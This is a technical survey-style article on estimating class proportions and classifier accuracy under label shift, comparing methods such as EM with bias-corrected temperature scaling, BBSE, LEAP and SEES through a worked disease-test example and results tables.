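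The experiments also covered three medical datasets, with classifiers trained on 50 examples per class and tested on data where the smaller class made up 20%. EM estimated this share at 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disorders, while the confusion-matrix method estimated 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5%. Adapting the diabetes classifier with EM raised its accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, close to the 78.3% possible with the true proportions.

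### What goes wrong without calibration

Unlike BBSE, EM has no protection against distorted confidences, because it treats each output as a true probability. Suppose the disease test came with software that squared the odds, as a temperature of ½ would. The software would then report a 0.917 probability of "sick" after a positive result and a 0.998 probability of "healthy" after a negative one. EM would estimate that 30.9% of the clinic's patients are sick.

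That is almost the raw share of positive tests. If a classifier is certain of every label, multiplying its probabilities by weights changes nothing, because a probability of zero stays zero, so EM just counts predictions. The more overconfident a network is, the closer EM comes to just counting its predictions.

The accuracy estimate is affected even more. Averaging the updated probabilities gives 0.988, which is worse than the 0.973 from averaging the overconfident outputs directly. Using the same wrong proportions to weight the class-wise accuracies gives 0.863, which is still 7 points too high. However, the class-wise accuracies come from labelled data, so the overconfidence doesn't affect them. When calibration is doubtful, they are the safer way to turn EM's proportions into an accuracy estimate.

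EM also needs the strictest form of calibration, which applies to the whole list of class probabilities jointly. Garg, Wu and colleagues construct a three-class example in which each class's probability is calibrated separately, but the three are not calibrated jointly. The true target shares are 80%, 10% and 10%. Even with unlimited data, EM settles on 83.5%, 8.0% and 8.4%, and the updated probabilities give an estimated accuracy of 0.688 instead of the true 0.70.

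### Bias-corrected temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the usual remedy for overconfidence, but a single temperature can leave a network predicting some classes too often on average and others too rarely. Alexandari and colleagues therefore add a constant b_j for each class. With z_j as the network's raw score for class j, the calibrated probabilities are

f_j(x) = exp(z_j/T + b_j) / Σ exp(z_i/T + b_i)

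They call this bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS), and choose T and the constants to make the labels of held-out source data as probable as possible. At the best-fitting constants, the mean probability of each class equals that class's share of the held-out data. (This follows from setting the derivative with respect to b_j to zero.)

The equality matters because EM divides by the source proportions p(y), which can be obtained by counting labels or by averaging the classifier's outputs. Alexandari and colleagues proved that if the target is identical to the source, EM estimates no change only when p(y) is the average output. For example, the overconfident disease test's average probability of "sick" on the source is 0.073. If p(sick) is set to the true 0.10, EM estimates 0.070, even though the proportion of sick people hasn't changed. If p(sick) is set to 0.073, EM returns 0.073. At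 the clinic, using 0.073 instead of 0.10 raises the estimated weight for the sick from 3.1 to 4.3, closer to the true weight of 5.

The choice of p(y) can greatly affect accuracy after adaptation. Alexandari and colleagues used a network that grades photographs of the retina on a five-point scale for diabetic eye disease. They raised the proportion of healthy eyes from 73% in the source to 90% in the target. When they adapted the network after ordinary temperature scaling, accuracy rose by about 2 points with p(y) from average outputs but fell by 92 points with p(y) from label counts. With BCTS, both choices gave the same gain of nearly 4 points, as they should if the two versions of p(y) are equal.

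Their main experiments compared how well different methods estimated the weights. For the CIFAR datasets, they trained ten networks and ran ten trials with each, drawing new target proportions at random for each trial. A few classes dominate the target and others almost vanish under the severe shifts, while all classes stay fairly close to equal under the mild ones. The table gives the median squared error of the weights, multiplied by 1,000, at the largest sample sizes.

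| Estimator | CIFAR-10, severe | CIFAR-10, mild | CIFAR-100, severe | CIFAR-100, mild | Retina, 90% healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM, uncalibrated | 7.95 | 0.60 | 1,716 | 363 | 56.7 |
| EM, temperature | 6.93 | 0.58 | 305 | 139 | 52.7 |
| EM, BCTS | 0.22 | 0.47 | 116 | 88 | 10.4 |
| Soft BBSE, BCTS | 1.04 | 0.48 | 304 | 97 | 14.2 |
| Soft RLLS, BCTS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 236 | 73 | 22.5 |

Under severe shift on CIFAR-10, the class constants reduce EM's error about thirtyfold. The standard measure of calibration error falls only from 1.0% to 0.9%, because it is computed from the largest probability alone. A network can therefore pass the usual calibration check and still be unsuitable for EM.

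Under mild shift, EM's advantage disappears. The methods tie on CIFAR-10, and RLLS wins on CIFAR-100, probably because its penalty favours small changes.

Alexandari and colleagues did not estimate the accuracy of an unchanged classifier, but their results can be used to bound the error of such an estimate. When the source classes are equally common, the summed absolute error in the proportions is at most the square root of the mean squared error in the weights. For severe shifts on CIFAR-100, this upper bound is 0.34 for EM and 0.55 for BBSE, both with BCTS. If class-wise accuracies are known and range from 40% to 90%, the error in overall accuracy would be at most 9 points with EM's proportions and 14 with BBSE's.

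### Two sources of error, and what the confusion matrix discards

Garg, Wu and colleagues explain these results by splitting EM's error in two. In simplified form, their bound for m target inputs is

error in the weights ≤ (1/σ) × (A/√m + B × calibration error)

where A and B are constants and σ measures how sharply the likelihood curves around its maximum. Collecting more target inputs shrinks only the first term. The calibration error, measured on the source, has two parts of its own. One comes from having only n labelled examples for calibration and shrinks like 1/√n. The other is whatever the chosen type of calibration can't fix, such as the class biases that a single temperature leaves behind, and it doesn't shrink at all.

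If the calibration method is flexible enough, EM's error falls at the same rate as BBSE's, so the rate can't explain why EM does better. To find the cause, researchers ran the likelihood method on coarse probabilities. They gave each input the class proportions found among all source inputs with the same predicted label, which is the information in a confusion matrix. The disease test's probabilities already have this form. The results were about as poor as BBSE's on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. EM's advantage therefore comes from the finer probabilities, not from maximising a likelihood.

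How much EM gains from the finer detail in the probabilities depends on the shift. One of their artificial problems has two classes whose inputs follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +1 and −1. If the source probabilities are known exactly and the target classes are equally common, a direct calculation shows that BBSE needs about 18% more inputs than EM for the same precision. If one class makes up only 1% of the target, BBSE needs nearly five times as many, because most inputs it assigns to the rare class belong to the other one, and only the probabilities distinguish clear cases from doubtful ones.

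EM isn't always the best choice. The constrained confusion-matrix estimator of Sipka and colleagues usually beat other methods, including EM with BCTS. One possible reason is that calibrating a whole list of probabilities is especially hard when many classes look alike.

### Updating the proportions one input at a time

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, published in April 2026, keeps the Bayes update but replaces EM's averaging with a running count of labels. Besides label shift, it assumes that the classifier's probabilities are close to the true ones and that the classifier is highly confident about most inputs. The most confident predictions should then almost all be correct, so their labels give a first estimate of the proportions. The method goes through the remaining inputs in order of decreasing confidence, updating each one's probabilities with the current proportions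 and adding its most probable label to the count. At the end, it updates the probabilities for all the inputs once more with the final proportions and counts their most probable labels.

The size of the confident group equals the lowest class-wise accuracy on the source. The paper's justification is that accuracy under label shift can't fall below this value. This is true, but the correct predictions need not be the most confident ones. On the disease test, the lowest class-wise accuracy is 0.60, and the most confident 60% of results are all negative, so the first estimate is that nobody is sick. This gives "sick" a weight of zero, so the method relabels every positive result as healthy. Its final estimate is that 0% of patients are sick, at a clinic where half of them are.

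Image networks are much more accurate than this test, and there the method does well. The experiments used 50 random sets of target proportions for each degree of shift. These are the mean squared errors of the weights under severe shift, again multiplied by 1,000, with 2,500 validation images for CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for MNIST:

| Dataset and calibration | RLLS | EM | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
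| CIFAR-10, uncalibrated | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| CIFAR-10, BCTS | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| MNIST, uncalibrated | 2.62 | 2.99 | 3.14 |
| MNIST, temperature | 2.61 | 3.50 | 3.74 |
| MNIST, BCTS | 2.60 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

With BCTS, the incremental method beats EM on both datasets, and under mild shift on CIFAR-10 its error is less than a third of EM's (0.33 against 1.15). EM is slightly ahead in two of the MNIST rows, although according to the abstract the incremental method consistently outperforms maximum likelihood under different calibrations. When the calibration has no class-specific constants, RLLS beats both methods. The incremental method also ends by counting predicted labels, and these counts stay biased even with unlimited data unless the classifier's mistakes cancel.

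A result in an appendix contradicts Alexandari and colleagues on how to estimate the source proportions, p(y). On CIFAR-10 with temperature scaling, EM's error fell from 9.53 to 2.47, well below that of RLLS, when p(y) came from label counts instead of average outputs. The same choice had ruined EM's results with the retina classifier. This may be because CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, whereas some grades of eye disease are rare, and a small bias in a small p(y) greatly distorts the weight. With BCTS the choice hardly matters, since EM's error is 3.16 with average outputs and 3.17 with label counts.

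## Estimating the whole table of hits and errors, with its uncertainty

Estimated class proportions can provide more than overall accuracy. Doctors at the outbreak clinic may care more about how many sick patients the test misses, or how often a positive result is correct. *LEAP* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025) therefore estimates every cell of the target's confusion matrix, from which any such measure can be calculated. Most other methods estimate a single measure and need retraining for each new one.

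For the disease test, the cells as shares of all patients are:

| | Source | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, tests positive (TP) | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Sick, tests negative (FN) | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| Healthy, tests positive (FP) | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Healthy, tests negative (TN) | 0.882 | 0.490 |
| Accuracy | 0.942 | 0.790 |
| F1 | 0.674 | 0.741 |

F1 is a common measure for rare classes. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive results that are right) and recall, and it ignores the healthy people who test negative:

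F1 = 2 TP / (share testing positive + share truly sick) = 0.60 / (0.31 + 0.50) = 0.741

The outbreak lowers the test's accuracy by 15 points but raises its F1 by 7, because recall stays at 0.60 while precision rises from 0.769 to 0.968.

### More equations than unknowns

With k classes there are k² unknown cells. Volpi and colleagues list four groups of linear equations that the cells must satisfy:

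1. All the cells add up to 1 (one equation).
2. The cells for each predicted class add up to the share of target inputs that receive that prediction (k equations).
3. Within each true class, the cells keep the rates measured on the source (k² equations). This is the label shift assumption.
4. The cells for each true class add up to its estimated proportion (k equations).

That makes (k + 1)² equations, or nine for the four cells of the disease test. Four of them are enough:

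TP + FN + FP + TN = 1

TP + FP = 0.31

TP = 0.60 × (TP + FN)

TP + FN = 0.50

The solution is the clinic column above. It also satisfies the other five equations, because the 50% came from BBSE, which solves for the class proportions at which the source rates reproduce the predicted shares. The equations can conflict only if the proportions come from a different method.

Volpi and colleagues prefer KDEy, which trains a separate classifier on the labelled validation data, fits a smooth density to that classifier's output probabilities within each class, and finds the mixture of these densities that best matches the target. Suppose KDEy estimates that 45% of patients are sick. At the source rates, 28.1% of tests should then be positive, but the clinic sees 31%. The versions of LEAP handle this 2.9-point surplus differently.

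S-LEAP ignores the surplus and multiplies each source cell by its class's weight, q(y)/p(y). The original LEAP picks k² equations from the four groups and drops those for one class, a choice the paper calls arbitrary. O-LEAP ("overconstrained") keeps all the equations and uses least squares to find the valid table that comes closest to satisfying them.

| With 45% estimated sick | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | F1 |
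|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cells | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.490 | 0.790 | 0.741 |
| S-LEAP | 0.270 | 0.180 | 0.011 | 0.539 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| LEAP, keeping the rate for the sick | 0.270 | 0.180 | 0.040 | 0.510 | 0.780 | 0.711 |
| LEAP, keeping the rate for the healthy | 0.299 | 0.151 | 0.011 | 0.539 | 0.838 | 0.787 |
| O-LEAP | 0.282 | 0.173 | 0.020 | 0.525 | 0.807 | 0.745 |

The arbitrary choice of which rate LEAP keeps changes the accuracy estimate by almost 6 points. If LEAP keeps the detection rate of 60%, it has to count the whole surplus as false positives, whereas if it keeps the false positive rate of 2%, it has to count the surplus as sick people.

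O-LEAP treats the classes alike and divides the surplus equally between true and false positives, which leaves accuracy almost unchanged. With two classes, solving the least-squares problem shows that O-LEAP's accuracy estimate equals the one S-LEAP would give if its class proportions were moved slightly towards BBSE's. Here they move from 45% to 45.5%, and they never move more than a quarter of the way to BBSE's unless a cell reaches zero. O-LEAP therefore adds little to a two-class accuracy estimate, though it can still change F1.

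The same group's *QuAcc* (Volpi, Moreo Fernandez and Sebastiani, 2025) takes a more direct approach. It treats each cell as a separate class and uses a prior estimator to find the cell's share. This requires outputs that differ between cells. In the disease test, sick and healthy people who test positive get identical outputs, so only the source rates can separate them.

### How well LEAP estimates accuracy

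Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani introduced LEAP in 2024 in *A Simple Method for Classifier Accuracy Prediction under Prior Probability Shift* and tested it on 29 two-class datasets of 150 to 5,473 examples. They set aside 30% of each dataset for testing, trained classifiers on half of the rest and fitted the accuracy estimators on the other half. They then drew 1,000 samples of 100 examples from the test data, choosing each sample's share of positives at random between 0 and 1, so label shift held by construction.

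The table gives the mean absolute error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points, averaged over the datasets. The difference-of-confidences results are for the full version of the method, which learns from a set of validation samples how changes in average confidence relate to changes in accuracy.

| Classifier | Source accuracy, unchanged | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | LEAP with BBSE | LEAP with KDEy |
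|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10.8 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 13.2 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Support vector machine | 17.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Neural network | 8.7 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

LEAP with KDEy has the lowest error in every row, but its lead over difference of confidences is only 0.4 to 1.3 points. Some error is unavoidable because, even if the clinic's staff knew the true proportions and rates, chance alone would make the test's accuracy on a sample of 100 patients differ from its expected accuracy by about 3 points on average.

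Some errors were much larger than the averages. For a support vector machine on one of the wine datasets, LEAP with KDEy was off by 36.7 points, compared with 28.2 points for reusing the source accuracy. But on a dataset with only 2.1% positives, it reduced the error for logistic regression from 36.8 points to 6.8. Every method tended to have larger errors when the classifier was less accurate, which is when a reliable estimate matters most. The correlation between classifier accuracy and estimation error was −0.37 for LEAP with KDEy and −0.80 for reusing the source accuracy.

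The 2025 paper added O-LEAP, random forests and 24 datasets with three or more classes. Preliminary tests in 2024 had found no significant difference on such datasets between the methods, including reusing the source accuracy, but O-LEAP had the lowest average error both with two classes and with more. LEAP with BBSE did poorly with many classes, probably because BBSE estimates their proportions badly. Giving O-LEAP the true proportions instead of KDEy's estimates improved it only slightly, so most of its remaining error had other causes. With two classes, reusing the source accuracy was often best when the proportions had hardly changed.

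Volpi and colleagues also ran COT with class proportions from KDEy instead of the source proportions. With two classes, this version's error stayed fairly stable as the shift grew. With more classes, it had the lowest error under the most extreme shifts, although few datasets allowed shifts that large. This fits the view that outdated proportions are COT's main weakness under label shift.

In tests on samples of 10 to 10,000 inputs, O-LEAP's error kept falling as the sample grew, while the error of difference of confidences often levelled off. For F1, O-LEAP was again the best method most often, and difference of confidences did much worse than it with two classes. All of these datasets came from one repository, the classifiers were fairly simple, and the paper leaves deep learning to future work.

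### Are calibration, proportions and accuracy the same problem?

LEAP estimates accuracy from class proportions. Moreo proved that, with two classes, an oracle for calibration, for estimating class proportions or for estimating accuracy can be used to solve the other two tasks. An oracle is an imaginary method that gives the right answer for any set of unlabelled inputs.

Suppose the clinic has an oracle for class proportions. Its staff can apply it separately to the patients who test positive, 96.8% of whom are sick, and to those who test negative, 29.0% of whom are sick. This gives the accuracy:

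0.31 × 0.968 + 0.69 × (1 − 0.290) = 0.79

An accuracy oracle would report 0.968 for the first group and 0.710 for the second. Among negatives, the sick are the ones the test gets wrong, so the share of sick patients is

0.31 × 0.968 + 0.69 × (1 − 0.710) = 0.50

A calibration oracle turns the classifier's scores into probabilities that are calibrated on the target. The average of these probabilities is the share of sick patients. To get accuracy, the staff must again calibrate positives and negatives separately. Otherwise the oracle could assign everyone a probability of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated at this clinic but gives no information about the test. Conversely, a proportions oracle can calibrate a classifier by finding the share of positives among inputs with the same score. An accuracy oracle can also do this if it is first used to find the proportions.

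The three problems therefore share their limits. No method can recover target accuracy without an assumption about the shift, so none can recover the class proportions or calibrate the classifier without one either.

The equivalence does not mean that a good method for one problem is good for the others. An oracle works on any subset of the inputs, while a real estimator may work only on the whole. BBSE and EM both find the correct 50% for the clinic as a whole. Within the group that tested positive, however, all the outputs are identical, so BBSE has no equation it can solve. EM would keep the group's source share of 76.9% sick, and likewise 4.3% for the negatives. The accuracy estimate would then be

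0.31 × 0.769 + 0.69 × 0.957 = 0.899

which is the biased average confidence again. Using the overall proportions to reweight the class-wise accuracies, as LEAP does, avoids this problem.

The same errors can also affect one estimate more than another. Suppose an estimator puts the share of sick patients 20 points too low among those the classifier labels positive and 9 points too high among those it labels negative. These errors cancel in the overall share, which stays at 50%, but add up in the accuracy estimate, which falls to 0.67. Moreo also converted existing methods from one task to another, and some were competitive with methods designed for the task.

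### What an interval covers

Volpi and colleagues computed intervals around their accuracy estimates by bootstrapping, which repeats an estimate on many random resamples of the data to measure how much it varies. They drew 500 resamples of each test sample, which had 500 inputs in this experiment. O-LEAP's intervals were narrower than those of difference of confidences but contained the true accuracy less often, and the paper describes the coverage of both as rather low.

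One likely reason is that resampling only the target inputs ignores the uncertainty in the source rates. Suppose the clinic tests 500 patients, and developers measured the disease test's rates on 1,000 people from the source population, about 100 of them sick. Resampling only the patients would give a 95% interval of about ±2.7 points. The full standard error is 4.3 points, nearly all of it from the source sample, so that interval would contain the true accuracy only about 46% of the time.

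Intervals for class proportions have the same weakness. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* simulates two classes with bell-shaped score distributions and compares 90% intervals from several estimators of the class proportions. Some standard formulas ignored the uncertainty from the training sample, and the paper suggests bootstrapping instead. The confusion-matrix method, BBSE's hard form, gave the longest intervals. Maximum likelihood and the soft form of BBSE gave the shortest reliable intervals. A more accurate classifier also shortened the intervals, even though BBSE can work with a poor one.

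An error in the measured detection rate affects the class-wise accuracy as well as the estimated proportions, so rescaling an interval for the proportions doesn't give a correct interval for accuracy. With 1,000 patients and the same 1,000 source people, the correct margin for accuracy is ±8.2 points, while rescaling the margin for the share of sick patients would give ±3.7.

It is therefore better to compute the uncertainty of accuracy itself. *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2026) proposes three algorithms that return a measure of uncertainty with each accuracy estimate. Two build on prior estimators and one is Bayesian. In their experiments, one of the three often gave the best balance between an accurate estimate and a good interval. The joint distribution that Ziegler and Czyż compute could also provide the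 uncertainty of accuracy, since each draw contains a set of proportions and a confusion matrix, which together give a value for accuracy.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a small labelled sample with a model's predictions for a large unlabelled one. To estimate a mean, the method averages the predictions over the unlabelled data and subtracts the average prediction error in the labelled data, called the rectifier. If both samples come from the same population, the confidence interval is valid even if the predictions are poor, and good predictions make it narrower. For example, showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms required 189 labelled images with this method and 449 with the standard one.

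The method can estimate accuracy by using the confidence as a prediction of whether the classifier is right, but the interval is misleading if the labels come from a population other than the one being estimated. The disease test is calibrated on the source, so the rectifier there is zero and the estimate for the clinic is again 0.899. With 1,000 people in each sample, the 95% interval runs from 0.884 to 0.914, far above the true accuracy of 0.79.

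Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their framework to some forms of distribution shift, including label shift. Under label shift, the correction has to use the confusion matrix instead of a single average error, and a valid interval must account for sampling error in both the matrix and the predicted class shares.

| Interval for target accuracy | Chance in the target sample | Chance in the source sample | Assumption about the shift |
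|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, with calibration taken as given | Covered | Not covered | Still calibrated |
| BBSE or LEAP, resampling only the target | Covered | Not covered | Label shift |
| BBSE or LEAP, resampling both samples | Covered | Covered | Label shift |
| Bayesian model of proportions and matrix | Covered | Covered | Label shift |
| Prediction-powered, with target labels | Covered | No source sample used | None |

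None of these intervals allows for the possibility that its assumption is false. If only 10% of the clinic's patients are sick and a faulty batch of tests explains the surplus positives, true accuracy is 0.71, but LEAP still estimates 0.79. With 1,000 people in each sample, an interval that accounts for chance variation in both samples runs from 0.708 to 0.872, which just includes the true accuracy. With 10,000 in each, the interval runs from 0.764 to 0.816 and excludes the true accuracy. The F1 estimate is even further off, at 0.741 when the true value is 0.29.

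Fresh labels from the clinic make the assumption unnecessary. A random sample of 100 labelled patients gives accuracy to within about 8 points without using the test's source confidences. Adding those confidences through prediction-powered inference would slightly widen the margin to 8.6 points, because they predict so poorly which results are right during the outbreak.

### Choosing between classifiers

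Sometimes the staff only need to know which of several classifiers will be most accurate. An alternative to the disease test is right for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, so its accuracy is 0.90 both on the source and at the clinic. The disease test is more accurate than this on the source, at 0.942, but less accurate at the clinic, at 0.79. Under label shift, the two are equally accurate when 21% of patients are sick, so an estimate of that share only has to fall on the correct side of 21%. Estimates of 35% and 65% would lead to the same choice.

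In *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift*, Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025) use this idea to choose a classifier for each new batch of unlabelled data. They trained classifiers of four types with many settings, estimated the accuracy of each on the batch with O-LEAP, and used the one with the highest estimate. The accuracy of the chosen classifiers averaged 77.1% over all datasets, with 1,000 simulated batches from each. Choosing by accuracy on labelled source data gave 74.5%, and a neural network with default settings gave 74.3%. The methods performed similarly when the class proportions had changed little, and the advantage of O-LEAP grew with the size of the change.

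Accuracy rose most on a dataset called "german", from 49.6% to 76.9%. A classifier that always predicted the same class would get the lower figure and its wide spread across batches. Choosing with O-LEAP did worse on some datasets, such as one on wine quality, where accuracy fell from 42.3% to 34.9%.

The winning classifier's estimated accuracy is likely to be too high, because choosing the highest of many noisy estimates favours overestimates. Estimating its accuracy again on a second batch from the same population would avoid this selection effect.

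## Did the class proportions change, or the inputs within each class?

Suppose another test for the disease classified everyone in the source population correctly and with full confidence, and 10% of them were sick. At a new clinic, it classifies half the patients as sick, again with full confidence. If the disease has spread and the test works as before, its accuracy is still 100%, which is BBSE's estimate. If 10% of the patients are sick, as in the source population, at least 40% of all results are false positives, so accuracy is at most 60%, which is COT's estimate.

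Neither testing more patients nor studying the raw measurements in more detail will show which of these is true. If a harmless virus made healthy people produce exactly the readings that only sick people used to produce, the clinic's unlabelled data could match the data from a real outbreak in every respect.

Covariate shift also implies an accuracy of 100% here, because each reading in the source data occurred in only one class. González and colleagues point out that both standard kinds of shift can occur together when the classes don't overlap. The harmless virus violates both assumptions, because the same reading no longer indicates the same class.

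### One set of data, several accuracies

Garg and colleagues proved that the source distribution and the target inputs determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if they determine q(y|x), the probability of each class for each target input.

Anyone who knows q(y|x) can calculate accuracy by averaging the probability that each prediction is right, which proves one direction. For the other direction, take two possible target populations that have the same inputs and fit the source data equally well, but differ in q(y|x). Build a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever class 1 is more probable in the first population than in the second, and class 1 wherever it is less probable. The classifier is wrong more often on all of these inputs in the first population, so its accuracy is lower there. But an estimator would receive identical data from both populations and return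 the same number.

The proof picks a classifier that brings out the difference, and a particular classifier may escape the problem. The four-class example with an accuracy of 0.40 for every mix of classes is one such case. The original disease test does not escape. At the clinic where 31% of tests are positive, three assumptions give three accuracies:

| Assumption | What stays the same | Share of sick | Accuracy |
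|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 76.9% of positives and 4.3% of negatives are sick | 0.27 | 0.899 |
| Label shift | 60% of the sick and 2% of the healthy test positive | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Faulty batch of tests | 10% of patients are sick, and 60% of the sick test positive | 0.10 | 0.71 |

All three fit the 31% exactly. Under covariate shift each result keeps its old meaning, so accuracy equals the plain average confidence.

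Garg and colleagues give a similar example, in which the inputs of two classes follow bell curves. A method that is right under covariate shift is wrong under label shift, and vice versa. They state that every classifier's error rate differs between the two shifts. This is slightly too strong, because the error rates are equal for any target proportions if the source classes are equally common and the classifier draws its boundary halfway between them.

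### Cause and effect as grounds for label shift

Label shift means that the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. Sick patients, for example, must be as severely ill as before, with the same mix of strains, and the camera or laboratory must record them in the same way.

Lipton and colleagues defend the assumption for cases where the class causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms and objects cause the images of them. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, also considers it appropriate in such cases. The argument is that p(y) and p(x|y) come from separate processes. How many people catch pneumonia depends on contagion, while the look of an infected lung depends on what the bacteria do there. An outbreak changes p(y) but gives no obvious reason for p(x|y) to change. For a model that predicts heart disease from age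 and smoking, the inputs are the causes. A rise in smoking would change p(x) but might not change p(y|x), so covariate shift would be the more natural assumption.

But separate processes can both change. González and colleagues mention a sensor that becomes partly damaged, and a virus that mutates and causes different symptoms. In both cases the class still causes the inputs, but the inputs it causes are different.

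A class may also combine inputs with different causes. Ecologists who count plankton from underwater pictures group many species into a few broad classes. When one class grows, often only one of its species has multiplied, so the mix of pictures within the class changes too. If the ecologists had labelled every species separately, this would be ordinary label shift.

Who gets tested also matters. News of an outbreak may bring people with mild symptoms to a clinic that used to see only severe cases. In some tasks, the input causes the label rather than the reverse, as when people read comments and mark the toxic ones.

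González and colleagues used Amazon reviews to test how much such changes matter for estimates of class proportions. When they trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews, with half the reviews positive in both, EM was off by 20.0 percentage points on average, compared with 6.5 points for averaging the classifier's probabilities without any correction. In another experiment, they changed only the number of positive book reviews. The prior estimators got worse, while counting predictions got better because two errors partly cancelled. They conclude that the corrections can become "detrimental" and that there is no general way to identify the type of shift reliably.

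### A test that misses more of the sick

The CDC calls a test's detection rate a fixed characteristic, but the rate is an average over different kinds of patients. Suppose that the disease test detects 90% of sick children and 30% of sick adults. Half of the sick people in the source were children, which gives the familiar 60%. At the clinic, half the patients are again children and half of all patients are sick, but this time the outbreak has mostly struck adults, who make up five in six of the sick. The detection rate falls to

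(1/6) × 0.90 + (5/6) × 0.30 = 0.40

and the true accuracy to

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.69

Only 21% of tests are now positive. BBSE still uses the old rates, so its estimates are

share of sick = (0.21 − 0.02) / 0.58 = 0.33

accuracy = 0.98 − 0.38 × 0.33 = 0.86

When the test misses more sick people, BBSE estimates that fewer people are sick. The test is less accurate on sick people than on healthy people, so BBSE's accuracy estimate rises while true accuracy falls. At this clinic, each percentage-point drop in the detection rate lowers true accuracy by half a point and raises BBSE's estimate by a third of a point.

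An increase in false positives harms the estimate less. BBSE wrongly counts them as extra sick patients and lowers its accuracy estimate by about two thirds of the true fall. That is why the estimate was off by only 8 points for the faulty batch of tests, where the false positive rate had risen by 26 points, but is off by 17 points here.

COT, which assumes that 10% of patients are sick, also estimates an accuracy of 0.86. This is 17 points too high. The two methods' estimates differ by at most half a point, even though their assumptions are opposite and both are false here.

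### Weaker assumptions

BBSE requires only that the distribution of the classifier's predictions within each class stay the same. This is enough to estimate the class proportions and the accuracy of that one classifier. The X-ray machine with the new borders meets this condition, but the outbreak among adults does not.

Tasche proposes a different relaxation for two classes, which he calls "invariant density ratio" shift. The distribution of inputs may change within both classes, as long as the ratio of the two densities at each input stays the same. Each input then provides the same strength of evidence for the disease as before, but the proportions of inputs that provide strong and weak evidence may change.

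Suppose some disease tests are unreadable, equally often for sick and healthy patients, and the classifier labels every patient with an unreadable test healthy. The readable tests have the usual rates of 60% and 2%. In the source, 10% of tests were unreadable, but at the clinic a storage problem has raised this to 50%. Half the patients are sick.

| | Share of sick | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.645 |
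| BBSE | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| EM, weighting the source class-wise accuracies | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| EM, averaging the updated probabilities | 0.50 | 0.645 |

BBSE fails because the overall detection rate has fallen from 54% to 30%. EM succeeds because an unreadable test has a density ratio of 1, so it doesn't affect the estimated proportions. EM also succeeds under any other shift of Tasche's kind. Let r(x) be the density among the sick divided by the density among the healthy. Dividing the target density by 1 − q + q r(x) gives the target density among the healthy, which must add up to 1, so the true q satisfies the equation that defines EM's maximum.

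In the last two rows, the calibration is sound but the source class-wise accuracies are out of date, and only the updated probabilities give the right answer. This is the opposite of the earlier case, where calibration was doubtful and the advice was to rely on those accuracies.

Neither relaxation covers the outbreak among adults, but a third one does. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, define sparse joint shift. The labels and a few features may change together in any way, while the remaining features keep their distribution given the label and those few:

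q(other features | shifted features, y) = p(other features | shifted features, y)

Label shift is the special case with no shifted features. In an example of the general case, a company predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers are leaving in some states and fewer in others, but those who leave in a given state still resemble those who left there before.

At the clinic, the shifted feature is age. If the staff know this, they can apply BBSE to each age group separately:

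| | Share positive | Detection rate | BBSE's share of sick | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.167 | 0.90 | (0.167 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.17 | 0.967 |
| Adults | 0.253 | 0.30 | (0.253 − 0.02) / 0.28 = 0.83 | 0.413 |
| All patients | 0.210 | | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Both totals are now correct. BBSE went wrong on the same data only because it pooled the two groups. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) studies this simpler problem, in which the relevant feature is known in advance. In its example, which is also medical, the distribution of symptom intensity stays the same for people of a given age and disease status, but the disease becomes more or less common at each age.

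Chen and colleagues address the harder problem of finding the shifted features from unlabelled data. They prove that the target distribution is unique if the features that did not shift distinguish the classes well enough, a condition much like BBSE's requirement of an invertible matrix. This condition can hold only if fewer than half of the features may shift, because some features must lie outside any two candidate sets of shifted features. For example, if either a change in age or a change in region could explain the data, only the other features can show which explanation is right.

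Their method, SEES, weights the labelled source examples so that their inputs resemble the target inputs, using weights that depend only on the label and a few features. The classifier's accuracy on the weighted examples is then the estimate of its accuracy on the target data. On real datasets with natural shifts, SEES reduced the error of performance estimates by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. A later analysis, *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023), found inconsistencies in the algorithms that could hamper the search for the best solution, and suggested improvements. No such method can help if the data don't include the feature that shifted, which may be the case for severity of illness.

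Other researchers let every feature change within each class while the proportions change too, a combination called relaxed label shift in the RLSbench benchmark. One response is to look for a neural network representation whose distribution within each class is the same in both populations. BBSE then works for any classifier that uses only this representation. Matching only the overall distributions of the source and target representations is not enough. If 10% of people are sick in one population and 50% in the other, but the overall distributions are identical, a classifier that uses the representation will label the same share of people sick in both, so its error rates in the two populations must add up to at least 40%.

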